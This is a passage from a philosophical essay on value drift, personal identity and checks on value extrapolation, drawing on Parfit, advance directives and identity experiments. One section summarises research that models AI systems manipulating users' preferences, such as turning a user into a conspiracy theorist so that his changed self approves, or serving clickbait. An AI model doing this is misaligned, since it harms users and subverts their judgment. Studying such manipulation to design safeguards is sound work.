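Alexander's solution is a *Schelling fence*. He uses "Schelling point" to mean an arbitrary point that takes on special value as a dividing line. A Schelling fence is a Schelling point that people commit in advance to defend. Gandhi could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he doesn't trust his later self to keep it, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth.

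This lets Gandhi collect the $5 million safely. Volokh suggests that constitutional rights can work similarly: people who know that a right is secure may be more willing to accept small restrictions on it. But the fence has to withstand later selves who want to move it. Gandhi at 95 would like to take five more pills and put his own fence at 90. The friend's threat will stop him only if he would rather keep his possessions than gain another $5 million, and the pills may have changed what he values.

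*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* gives an everyday example of why timing matters. A man plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight, but at midnight he always prefers ten more minutes, and he is still playing at sunrise. Early in the evening, he can commit to stopping at midnight because it is a natural place to stop. By 12:01 he has lost that option, and might do better to promise to stop at the end of his turn.

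Armstrong has nothing like Gandhi's pill count or the player's clock to measure how far his values have drifted. He could write down a rule never to sacrifice human life for objects, which would stop Armstrong 7, but he would have to think of that danger before the process started. The prejudiced man could just as easily write down a rule against ever treating certain people as equals.

Armstrong suggested counting the attractors, the end points where the process can settle. He argued that if there are few, the result depends more on the process than on the starting values. When cousin_it replied that this might instead mean that objective morality exists, Armstrong imagined ten trillion moral starting points leading to a thousand attractors. He concluded that the process in that case would be flawed, because objective morality should produce only one attractor.

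A reader called gjm didn't see why. Most methods of searching for the best solution have far more possible starting points than acceptable end points. Picking out one of ten trillion starting points takes about 43 bits of information, and picking out one of a thousand end points takes about 10, so about 33 bits are lost. But if most of that lost information described people's individual mistakes, losing it would be an improvement.

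Having many attractors isn't reassuring on its own either. A process that gave each person a different stranger's values would have as many end points as starting points, and it would fail everyone. The number of attractors can give us reason to suspect a process, but it can't show whether one person's end point is faithful to their original values.

### No vote before the arguments

Lukas Gloor questioned whether Armstrong 1 should judge the result. Gloor imagined a white man in the eighteenth century who refuses to give rights to black people because women might be next. The man rejects a sound step because a later one horrifies him, and his horror rests on false beliefs. Gloor argued that Armstrong 1 should have no say in the final result until he has gone through all the arguments, because his present values might imply something even more absurd without his knowing it.

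Gloor agreed that something must have gone wrong in the chain as Armstrong told it, but he based this on the reasoning at each step, not on the conclusion. His approach is a good reason to distrust a veto from someone who has seen only the last stage. But hearing the arguments can itself change a person's values. Another reader, seed, pointed out that a hundred heartwarming stories might make a person care more about others, while a hundred stories of people treating each other badly might make them care less. And if going through all the arguments turns Armstrong 1 into Armstrong 7, Armstrong 1 never gets to judge the result.

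The readers of the post avoided this problem, at least for a short chain, by following the argument from one stage to the next without adopting its conclusions. They found the mistake about blurred lines. A person can often understand an argument without being persuaded by it, so V0 can check each step, which is more useful than approving or rejecting the final result, as long as the steps are few and simple enough to follow.

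### One history, three scores

The remaining disagreement is about whether earlier or later selves should have authority. Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied this choice mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI system acting over time. It consists of the possible states of the world, the actions the system can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a *reward function* that scores each step. The system looks for the *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

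In the standard model, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues added a *cognitive state*, which includes anything that affects how a person judges the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. The same action may have a different score under each reward function, so the designers must choose which score the system should maximize.

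In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. Natural Bob gives 10 points to a step without conspiracy theories and −100 to a step with them. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives −100 to a step without them and 100 to a step with them. If Bob starts in his natural state and the system runs for ten steps, the totals are:

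| Whose preferences score each step | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bob as he was at the start | 100 | −1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 1,000 |

Initial preferences favor leaving Bob alone, while current and final preferences favor turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Under current preferences, the system loses 100 points on the first of ten steps and gains 100 on each of the other nine, so three steps are enough to make the change worthwhile. Under final preferences, even one step is enough, because the new Bob approves of what the system did to the old one.

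In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the best policy differs for each way of scoring. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He doesn't pursue it unless his AI assistant encourages him, and if he becomes a poet, he hates the life. Under his initial preferences, the assistant should encourage him forever. Under his current preferences, it should leave him alone. Under his final preferences, it should encourage him until just before the end and then stop, so that by the end he longs to be a poet again and approves of the years he hated.

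Scoring by initial preferences can cause *lock-in*, where a system keeps someone's preferences from changing. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system keeps him one, and if he recovers anyway, it steers him back. Asking him again from time to time might not help, because a locked-in Bob would say he wants to stay that way. Derek's case shows that this method can also make a person miserable for the sake of an ambition he no longer has.

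Scoring by current preferences rewards the system for giving people preferences that are easier to satisfy. It also assumes that we can add one self's points to another's. Natural Bob could try to protect himself by raising his objection from 100 points to 10,000, but the other Bob could raise his score too, and neither would have a reason to stop. Scoring by final preferences gives the system the most freedom to manipulate Bob, because his earlier preferences don't count.

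Limiting how far ahead a system plans may help, because the system has less time to benefit from changing someone, but it may also lead the system to ignore later harm. In another of the model's examples, a system that looks only one step ahead shows users clickbait because they like it at first and only later lose trust in the recommendations.

Scoring by initial preferences works like an anchored check, and scoring by final preferences works like a backward check. Scoring by current preferences isn't quite a local check, because each Bob scores what happens to him and nobody directly scores the change from one Bob to the next. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future models could let people evaluate changes in their own reward functions. Gandhi would need such a model to express his objection to the sixth pill, because he objects to what he would become.

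Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a policy. Under the most cautious, a policy passes only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Policies that pass are still rejected if they could be improved for one self without making another worse off. This would probably work well for Gandhi, since even his more murderous selves should prefer five pills to none, and the original would veto a sixth. But natural Bob vetoes any exposure to conspiracy theories, and the prejudiced man could veto most of his own reform. Carroll and colleagues found that all eight methods either allow undesirable influence or are so cautious that the system often does nothing.

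Carroll and colleagues also explain why a better formula might not help. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised she does, even for times when she will be tired and won't welcome them. The scores and transitions are the same as Bob's. Yet many people would side with the Diana who has exercised and with Bob as he was before his change, and no formula that uses only these scores and transitions can do both. A fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but they doubt that designers could include everything morally relevant in practice.

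### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to supply some of the missing information. They think a rule that usually recommends inaction is of little use, because any system people use for long will influence them. They let the system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within several limits. One limit is that the system must not, on average, make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This limit could distinguish Bob from Diana, if the conspiracy theories are false and the trainer doesn't lie.

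It wouldn't protect Gandhi, whose pills needn't change any factual belief. For cases like his, Kanwal and Tran limit how far a person's preferences may move from a *baseline*, meaning how they would have developed under some other policy, such as no intervention. One limit applies to the distance from the baseline at each moment, and another to the sum of those distances over time. They describe the first as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula compares the person's preferences with the baseline at the same moment, not with the person's preferences one step earlier, so this limit is closer to an anchored check than a local one.

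Suppose Gandhi would have stayed at 100 without the pills. A limit of five points at any moment stops him after the fifth pill. If the limit instead applies to the sum of the gaps across all steps, and he takes one pill per step, the first five pills use up 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 points. Every further step at 95 uses another five, even if he never takes another pill. A total allowance that suits a short trial could therefore be much too small for a lifetime.

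Another limit requires that the person, looking back from the end, not be too dissatisfied with what happened. Bob the conspiracy theorist would easily pass this test, so it has to be combined with the other limits. Together they might catch more drift than any one would alone. However, Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch and leave others to choose the limits, the baseline and the measure of distance.

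The choice of baseline matters most for the prejudiced man. If he would have stayed prejudiced without the system, the limit on influence stops his reform, just as the anchored check did. Kanwal and Tran accept that a no-intervention baseline isn't good enough where existing preferences contain discrimination, addiction or violence. They suggest that an educational system could use a human tutor as its baseline. That might let the man's reform continue, but only because someone had already decided he should have a tutor.

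*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem beyond one user. It examines how the strength of an AI system's alignment interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social ties and differences between people. A population's values also change as generations replace one another, so the people whose values served as the anchor may no longer be alive to object.

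Drift is hard to measure even in one person. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that researchers often record people's moral preferences in a single session, although only repeated measurements can show whether and how those preferences change. If Gandhi's measured reluctance could be off by three points in either direction, a reading of 95 might mean that he had taken anywhere from two to eight pills. An anchored check would then need several measurements of Gandhi before the first pill, to show how much his answers vary on their own.

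## Parfit's Russian nobleman and the authority of an earlier self

A friend's threat can keep Gandhi from taking more than five pills only while he still values his possessions. The philosopher Derek Parfit describes a stricter arrangement, in which the later self can't undo the earlier self's decision without another person's consent.

### A promise to a younger husband

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only if his wife consents. He then asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard her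 husband as a "corrupted later self" and not as the man who asked for the promise. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, whatever the promise said. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. There are exceptions when something impairs a person's judgment. A friend who has promised never to give you cigarettes needn't give in when you beg for one, and Odysseus's crew were right to leave him tied to the mast while the Sirens sang.

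But Parfit supposes that the wife finds nothing wrong with her husband's judgment. If he still can't release her, it must be because he is, in some sense, not the man she made the promise to. Parfit thinks she could reasonably see it that way. She would be like someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children.

This is an anchored check in which the young man's ideals are the anchor and a third party, his wife, enforces them. But she may change too. Parfit thinks that a promise may bind people less as their connections to the self who made it weaken, and that this promise becomes especially binding if the husband changes much more than his wife does. If she has become as cynical as he has, her duty to the young man may also have weakened, and he has nobody else to represent him.

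The promise also makes no exception for growth. Suppose the husband discovers that the document will let a moneylender take the land from the peasants within a year. He still wants them to have it, so his request to revoke the document is a correction, like Fred's switch to box B, but his wife has promised to refuse. She could have promised instead to refuse unless he gave reasons that the young man would have accepted. He could then revoke the document because of the moneylender, but not because of a good argument against socialism that the young man was not yet able to appreciate.

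### Locke's memories and Reid's officer

Whether the older man is someone else depends on what makes anyone the same person over time. In the seventeenth century, John Locke proposed memory as the criterion, so that you are the person who did something in the past if you can remember doing it. Parfit points out that this would make it impossible to forget anything you had done, but he can't remember putting on his shirt that morning.

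Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century critic, gave the best-known objection to Locke's account, which he discusses in *Memory*. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, later captures an enemy flag as an officer, and in old age becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's criterion, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general isn't the same person as the boy. That is impossible, because identity, unlike approval in Gandhi's case, is transitive.

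Parfit repairs Locke's view with chains of memory. The general doesn't need to remember the flogging if he remembers being someone who remembered it. Parfit also includes links other than memory, such as the link between an intention and the act that carries it out, or the persistence of a belief, desire or character trait. *Connectedness* consists of these direct links, and there may be thousands of them between two days or only one. Two stages of a person are *strongly* connected if they have at least half as many links as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

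Strong connectedness isn't transitive, so identity can't consist in it. Parfit instead uses continuity, which is transitive when traced from earlier to later stages. He adds that the continuity must have the right kind of cause and that nobody else may be continuous with the same earlier person.

The repair resolves Reid's objection, but it also means a person can survive the loss of everything they cared about. Suppose each version of someone has ten concerns, and at each step a new concern replaces the oldest one. We can roughly match Parfit's rule by counting two versions as strongly connected if they share at least five concerns.

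| Stage | Concerns shared with the stage before | Concerns shared with V0 | Strongly connected to V0? | Continuous with V0? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| V1 | 9 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| V3 | 9 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| V5 | 9 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| V6 | 9 | 4 | No | Yes |
| V9 | 9 | 1 | No | Yes |
| V10 | 9 | 0 | No | Yes |
| V50 | 9 | 0 | No | Yes |

By V10 none of the original concerns is left, and continuity is still complete.

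The philosopher David Lewis gave a more vivid example in the 1970s. His Methuselah lives for 969 years, as in the Bible, but new memories crowd out the old ones. At 150 he remembers hardly anything from before he was twenty. His opinions and character at 90 have almost vanished by 220, and those at 220 have almost vanished by 350. Nothing dramatic ever happens to him, and he wouldn't say on any birthday that he had become someone else.

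### A measure with no natural threshold

Connectedness, unlike continuity, gives a checker a score that falls as the process moves away from the original person. But the score doesn't determine when to stop. In the table, the answer changes from yes to no between V5 and V6 only because the rule requires five shared concerns. Parfit says nobody could plausibly define precisely how many links are enough. Lewis needed a cutoff for Methuselah and used 137 years, without claiming the number was special.

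Parfit often describes a life as a series of "successive selves", much as historians divide a nation's past into periods, and he accepts that there are no fixed criteria for where one self ends. A man who robbed a bank this morning could say that only his past self did it, though nobody would have to believe him. The wife's description of her husband is more credible because it expresses what she thinks and isn't an invented excuse. That is a fair test of her sincerity, but it wouldn't settle a disagreement with a sister who loved the same young man and thinks he has simply grown up.

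The score also depends on what goes into it. A late stage could remember every day of V0's childhood but share none of V0's values, and a score that included memories would make it look close to V0. Parfit would prefer losing his memory to surgery that gave him a "quite different and obnoxious character". Someone checking value extrapolation should probably leave out most memories and compare only the two stages' values.

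Shared values should also count for less if they are common in the person's community. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by splitting in two, as amoebae do. The first is Eve, and the fiftieth down the line is Quinquagesima, who is fully continuous with Eve. She inherits Eve's ability to speak and to swim, but nothing that distinguishes Eve from others in the community. Similarly, V40 might share six of V0's ten concerns, such as avoiding pain and having friends, but if any of V0's neighbors would share those six, nothing particular to V0 has survived.

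Some losses of connectedness are also worse than others. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life. He would be much less connected to his later self, but he would welcome the change. If socialism and the music of Wagner were the only things that gave his life meaning, however, a change that left him a "tone-deaf floating voter" might be nearly as bad as death. He concludes that the value of his relation to a later person depends both on how connected they are and on what he thinks of that person's features.

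This is a sensible correction to simple counting, but it brings back the difficulty with anchored checks because it uses V0 to decide which losses matter. The prejudiced man might regard his prejudice as one of the things that give his life meaning.

### Whether the checker needs to know who is who

Lewis and Parfit agreed that psychological continuity and connectedness matter in survival, but disagreed about whether identity also matters. In *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, Lewis (1983) tries to show that both matter by treating a person as a whole made up of short-lived stages, each related to all the others by continuity and connectedness. No other stage is related to all of them in this way.

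For Methuselah, this means that any stretch of 137 years is a person, and these people overlap. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) contrasts this with the standard psychological view, on which a future person can be you without any direct connection to you. Methuselah is then one person who lives for 969 years, whereas on Lewis's view his body belongs to different people at different times. The two views would give different answers to whether V50 in the table is still V0, and no further information about the values of V0 and V50 could settle it.

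On Lewis's theory, with a cutoff of five shared concerns, V5 is part of six overlapping people, the first running from V0 to V5 and the last from V5 to V10. Lewis argues, about a different case, that a shared stage does the thinking for everyone it belongs to, so it can't want one thing on behalf of one of them and something else on behalf of another. If that is right, anyone who asks V5 whether to approve the next step will get a single answer, not separate ones on behalf of V0 and V10, and V0 has no special claim to that answer.

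Parfit thinks we should stop asking about identity. His main argument uses a case in which one person divides into two, each with the original's memories and character. The two can't both be the original, since they are different people, but the original's relation to each is as good as ordinary survival. In an earlier reply to Lewis, *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, he says the problem also arises in actual lives, because identity is all-or-nothing while the connections between parts of a life have degrees.

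The dividing case fits value extrapolation well. Suppose an AI system models how V0 would develop after hearing a set of arguments in one order, then again with the order reversed. This produces two versions of V40, both continuous with V0. Neither is V0 under Parfit's criterion of identity, because each has a rival. But if the first run faithfully developed what V0 cared about, starting a second run can't have made it less faithful. The relation between V0's values and the first result hasn't changed, so that relation must be what matters to a checker.

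This seems to me the right view of what to measure, and it lets a checker ignore some hard metaphysical questions, but it doesn't explain why V0 should obey the result. If V40 is a different person, V40's opinions may be no more than good advice, a worry Connie Rosati has raised against theories of ideal advisers. Calling V40 the same person wouldn't give those opinions authority either. The Russian's wife could accept that her husband is, strictly speaking, the man she married and still think he has lost the right to speak for that man's ideals.

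Parfit's theory is less helpful about the causes of a change. The "narrow" version of his psychological criterion requires normal causes, so a person's character is continuous through radical change if the change comes from growing older, from experience or from their own efforts, but not if it comes from direct tampering with the brain. This amounts to a process check. Parfit prefers versions that allow unusual causes, partly because he thinks that a machine that destroyed him and built an exact copy on Mars would preserve what matters. That may be true of exact copies, but a checker looking at large changes would still want to know whether they came from an argument or from tampering with the brain.

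### Instructions written before dementia

Hospitals use an arrangement much like the Russian's. In an *advance directive*, a patient who can still make decisions leaves instructions for a time when they can't, and another person, called a surrogate, has to apply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the usual legal order of priority. The surrogate follows the directive if there is one. If not, the surrogate tries to work out what the patient would have wanted from their past decisions and values. If that is impossible, the surrogate decides by what is good for patients in general. Working out what someone would have wanted is a modest form of value extrapolation, and courts already expect relatives to do it.

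The procedure suits unconscious patients but is harder to apply when the patient is awake and has changed. The encyclopedia describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and says, perhaps in a directive, that she doesn't want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect. She enjoys gardening and music, and her present interests seem to favor staying alive.

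Ronald Dworkin argues that the earlier woman should prevail. He separates *experiential* interests, such as the interest in enjoying an afternoon, from *critical* interests, such as the interest in having what one values become real. Giving an adult the dolls she once enjoyed is pointless if she would no longer enjoy them. But if a sailor cared about preserving his wooden boat, it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he has died. Dworkin thinks the woman's interest in avoiding an undignified end is like the sailor's, so she can still have it after she stops understanding it. He also argues that only the earlier woman was autonomous, meaning able to act from conviction and a sense of self.

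Rebecca Dresser makes two objections. First, a surrogate's decision can affect the present and the future but not the past, so it should serve the patient who is there now. Second, if dementia has changed the patient's psychology drastically enough, the patient may now be a different individual, and the directive would then be one person's instruction about another.

Allen Buchanan's answer to Dresser's second objection depends on how much connectedness survival requires. If it requires very little, most patients with dementia are still the people who signed their directives. A much higher requirement would undermine contracts, promises and criminal responsibility, which all assume that people survive a good deal of change. Buchanan and Dan Brock add that even when the original person is gone, the directive may apply if the patient left behind is no longer a person. The earlier self would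 then have "something like a property right" over its successor, as people have some say over what happens to their corpses. The encyclopedia notes that extending such a right to a conscious being is controversial.

Jeff McMahan sides with the earlier woman, but his view makes her authority harder to defend. He thinks our special concern for our own past and future should weaken as psychological connections weaken. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, replies that if McMahan is consistent, the directive's authority must weaken too. The same rule would be perverse in a check on value extrapolation, because the process could escape the check by drifting further. V0's objections would count for a lot while the process stayed close to V0's values and for almost nothing by V40.

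By contrast, the Russian's promise binds his wife more tightly the more he changes. The difference may be partly because the young man is disposing of land, whereas a directive disposes of somebody's life. *When Suicide is not a Self-Killing* (Dowie, 2024) offers a basis for directives that would survive a complete loss of continuity. Dowie accepts Parfit's view of identity but treats a directive as a contractual obligation, which, like a life insurance policy, can take effect after the person who arranged it has gone.

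Most arguments for directives don't apply well to value extrapolation, however, because they depend on the later self being less capable. Dworkin gives authority to the earlier woman because she was autonomous and the later one isn't. Agnieszka Jaworska sets a lower standard. She thinks a patient's present interests should prevail as long as the patient can still value things, such as family ties, even if the patient is too confused to act on those values without help. V40 would easily meet either standard. It is supposed to know more and think better than V0, so on these arguments V0 has no right to overrule it.

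But V0 may not need authority over V40. A directive determines what happens to the later patient, while value extrapolation, if it only models the later stages, determines what happens to the person who is alive now. V40 is then only a prediction and has no life for V0 to interfere with. V0 can decline to be governed by V40's values, as anyone can decline a stranger's advice, without claiming any authority over V40. If a system really changes the person step by step, though, as it changed Bob into a conspiracy theorist, V40 is a living person and Dresser's objections apply in full.

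### Values that nobody had at the start

All these arrangements treat V0's values as the source of authority, which leaves a puzzle about growth. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, states it as a dilemma adapted from Galen Strawson. A person's new value either follows from the values they already had or it doesn't. If it follows, they have only worked out what they were already committed to, and nothing fundamental has changed. If it doesn't, it came from chance or outside influence, so the change wasn't their own work.

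Suppose a man values his health and joins a gym, expecting to come to like exercise. His new liking serves an old value, so he hasn't created a new self. If he hates exercise, he has to decide whether health is worth it, and he presumably decides based on some other value he already holds. If he has no such basis, he chooses on a whim. Callard finds the same division in a later essay by Noggle, who contrasts changes that follow a self's "internal logic" with intrusions such as "nefarious brain surgery".

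If the dilemma is sound, an anchored check can approve only growth that V0's values already imply. It would easily approve a case Callard discusses, in which a Wall Street banker quit to attend clown school. He had wanted to be a clown since he was a teenager, but went into computers and then finance after his parents discouraged him. Callard observes that he had very little to learn. The check would be much less likely to approve the same change in someone who had never seen any value in clowning.

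Callard's solution is *aspiration*, in which a person works to acquire a value that they can't yet fully appreciate. For example, a woman who is bored by classical music suspects that she is missing something. She enrolls in a course, listens to the same quartet over and over, and sometimes pretends to enjoy it. Her present values don't fully justify the effort. According to Callard, her attempts are better or worse by the standard of the music lover she is trying to become. The later self therefore has authority over the earlier one, who looks up to her.

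The woman's present desires and beliefs can cause everything she does, so the future doesn't have to cause the past for her later self to set the standard for whether she is succeeding. Callard also returns to the sailors who rebuild their ship at sea, and points out that they don't have to keep its shape. They could turn a rowboat into a warship, or even an airplane, as long as they do the work on board.

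That is a convincing description of how people come to love music or become parents, and it shows why resemblance to V0 is too strict a test of growth. It is much less useful for inspecting V20. The standard belongs to V40, who doesn't exist yet, so the checker has to wait and then ask V40, which is a backward check with all the dangers of self-ratification. The description can also fit a recruit to a cult, who may repeat exercises he doesn't understand, pretend to feel what he doesn't, and look up to the member he hopes to become. Callard explains how people can be responsible for their new values, but doesn't offer a way to tell good ones from bad. She grants that aspirants may give up known goods for something that "may or may not be good".

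Still, her account suggests things to look for at a middle stage. Aspirants depend on teachers and mentors who already love what the aspirants are struggling to love. V0 can meet those people before the course begins, see how they live, and talk to others who dropped out. V0 can therefore learn something about a distant stage in advance, but only if somebody has already reached it. The hunter-gatherer Fred could visit a programmer, but a present-day person couldn't meet someone who thinks better than any human alive.

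A checker could also ask whether the person at V20 is working toward the change or just undergoing it. The Russian never tried to become a cynic, and his wife could fairly hold that against his request. But the prejudiced man never tried to become tolerant either, since he only took a job, so the same test would count against his change.

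## Experiments on who counts as the same person

In Parfit's example, the Russian's wife has to decide whether her husband is still the man who asked for her promise. Any check based on a human's answer to "is this still you?" or "is this still him?" depends on a judgment like hers. Psychologists have collected such judgments from several thousand people.

### Conscience and memory

Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, asked 148 Americans to imagine Jim, an accountant who needs a partial brain transplant after a car crash. Each participant read one version. Jim wakes up unchanged in one, and in the others he has lost his ability to recognize objects, his memories, his desires or his conscience. Participants then rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed,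 2.7 when he couldn't recognize objects, 3.7 when he had lost his memories or his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience. Only the last average is on the disagreeing side of the neutral point, 4.

In another of their experiments, 209 people imagined pills that each remove a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0 to 100 percent. Moral traits averaged 61, personality traits such as shyness 52, and memories, desires and perception between 38 and 40. Among memories, losing cherished ones of time with one's parents scored 53, while losing those of commuting to work scored 22. Another 79 people imagined meeting an old friend after forty years, and they too rated moral changes highest (62) and changes in memory much lower (36).

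So people already do roughly what a checker of value extrapolation should do: they compare values and mostly ignore memories. But many of the things people value have little to do with morality, and participants gave a score of only 36 to a pill that removed the wish to be a doctor and 29 to one that removed the enjoyment of rock music. If a late stage stayed kind and honest but dropped the work and music that V0 cared about most, an outside judge might well say that V0 was still there, while V0 might disagree. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that memories and preferences may define us more to ourselves than to other people.

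The main finding has held up so far. In *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, Feldman and Wong (2025) report replicating it and also comparing morality with ideology and religion. It is less clear that everyone judges this way, or that morality itself is the cause. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a summary of follow-up work, reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, or none. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose argue from three studies that people respond directly to the loss of a person's purpose, not to moral change. If they are right, someone who gave up a lifelong calling might seem like a new person even if they were as kind as before.

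### Relatives of patients with dementia

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) also studied real cases. They surveyed 248 people who had watched someone close to them, usually a husband or wife, change over several years. They recruited these people through online support groups for three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia (76 patients) often damages empathy, honesty and self-control. Alzheimer's disease (114) is best known for memory loss, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, or ALS (58), mainly impairs movement.

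Relatives rated, from 1 to 5, how much they sensed that the patient was still the same person underneath. The average was 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although they rated the three diseases as about equally disabling in daily life. Strohminger and Nichols estimated how strongly each kind of change was related to perceived identity change, holding the others fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change was associated with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The figure for memory loss was −0.03, effectively zero.

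The result on memory is less secure than it appears from that figure. Relatives of the Alzheimer's patients answered more detailed questions about memory, and within this group the figure for memory loss was 0.28, about half the figure for moral change. It wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.097), but a sample of 114 is too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each relative also rated both the symptoms and the change of identity, so a wife who already felt that her husband was a stranger may have been more likely to call him dishonest.

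Strohminger and Nichols had good reason not to ask the patients, who are often unaware of their illness. But in a check on value extrapolation, V0 may be the one answering, and Strohminger and Nichols think moral change may matter less when people judge their own identity.

### Changes that the judge likes

Dementia mostly changes people for the worse, so the survey can't show how people judge a large improvement. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested this with the story of Phineas Gage, a railroad worker who survived an iron rod through the skull in 1848 and whose friends reportedly said he was "no longer Gage". Of 140 participants, some read about a kind Phineas who became cruel, and the others about a cruel Phineas who became kind. They then read about two characters, Art, who thinks that Phineas is the same person but has changed, and Bart, who thinks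 that Phineas no longer exists and a different man has taken his place. Participants rated whom they agreed with on a scale from 1 (Art) to 7 (Bart).

Tobia ran a similar test on Parfit's Russian with another 140 people. In the reversed version, the young man wants to keep the land from the peasants and makes his wife promise to hold him to it, but later he wants to give it away. A third story comes from Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*. John has given brain scans and personal data to some researchers. Brain surgery reverses his character, and he asks the researchers to destroy the data. The average ratings, where higher numbers mean "a different person", were:

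| Story | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---:|---:|
| Phineas Gage | 2.61 | 3.26 |
| The Russian and his land | 2.85 | 3.63 |
| John and his research data | 2.77 | 3.80 |

In all three stories, the man seemed more like a different person to participants when he had changed for the worse than when he had changed equally for the better. But all six averages are below 4, so participants leaned toward "same person" even when Phineas became cruel. The effect is also modest. If you picked one reader of each Gage story at random, the reader of the deterioration story would give the higher rating only about 60 percent of the time, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve.

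The Russian's case has a further problem. Participants who sided with Art also had to accept that the husband could release his wife from her promise, and those who sided with Bart had to accept that he couldn't. The peasants get their land under Bart's answer in the original story and under Art's in the reversed one. Participants who only wanted the peasants to have the land would therefore produce Tobia's result even if they had no opinion about identity.

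The Gage story avoids this problem, but it has another possible explanation. A contributor to The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's work reports William Hirstein's view that the real Gage may have seemed like someone else because he had lost rational capacities vital to personal identity, such as self-restraint.

Some experiments study the "true self", the part of a person that people regard as deepest and most essential. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to think this self is good, and that an observer's own values influence what they take it to be. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original experiments with 803 Americans, compared with 130 and 201 participants in the originals.

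In the first experiment, participants read about people who had changed and said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from others, or from neither. They credited the true self with 68 percent of the good changes and 54 percent of the bad ones. The figure was 65 percent for a change away from alcoholism and 35 percent for a change toward it. The pattern reversed for changes in a boss, where 44 percent credited the true self when the boss changed for the better and 59 percent did so when the boss changed for the worse.

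In the second experiment, participants rated on a nine-point scale how far a change reflected someone's true self, and their ratings depended on their politics. Liberals gave an average of 6.1 to changes toward liberal views, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment, and 4.9 to changes toward conservative views, such as from atheism to religion. Conservatives gave 5.6 to the liberal changes and 6.6 to the conservative ones. Lee and Feldman found a much larger political effect than the original experiment had. Strohminger points out in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* that vanity doesn't explain such results, because people are also generous about the true selves of others.

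A judge may therefore accept drift because they like the result, or reject growth because they don't. Suppose the Russian becomes a devout monarchist after years of hearing only one side of the argument. A conservative judge might see his true self emerging, while a liberal judge with the same record might see a corrupted later self. An outside judge thus brings their own values into the process. If V0 judges, the values at least belong to the right person, but the prejudiced man may still regard his tolerant successor as an impostor.

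Tobia leaves open whether improvement preserves identity better than deterioration does. Even if it does, V0 and the judge may disagree about what counts as an improvement. Tobia suggests exposing the influence of such value judgments with Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's "reversal test", which asks people to consider the same change in the opposite direction. One group of judges could read that a person moved from V0's values to V40's, and another could read the reverse. If the first group said "same person" much more often, that would probably be partly because they liked V40's values. The test could reveal bias in a panel, but it wouldn't work well on V0, who knows which values came first.

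It might also help to ask how much someone would change, rather than whether they would become a different person. When Strohminger and Nichols asked how much a pill would change someone, a pill that removed psychopathy scored 74 and one that removed empathy scored 64. People can evidently recognize an improvement as a large change, even if they are reluctant to say that it produces a different person.

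### Identity or resemblance

Paul Bloom, who had worked on the true-self experiments, and Christina Starmans objected to this whole line of research in 2018, arguing that the studies measure similarity rather than identity. When a mother says that her son came back from the war a different person, she means that he has changed a great deal, not that he has ceased to exist and been replaced by a stranger.

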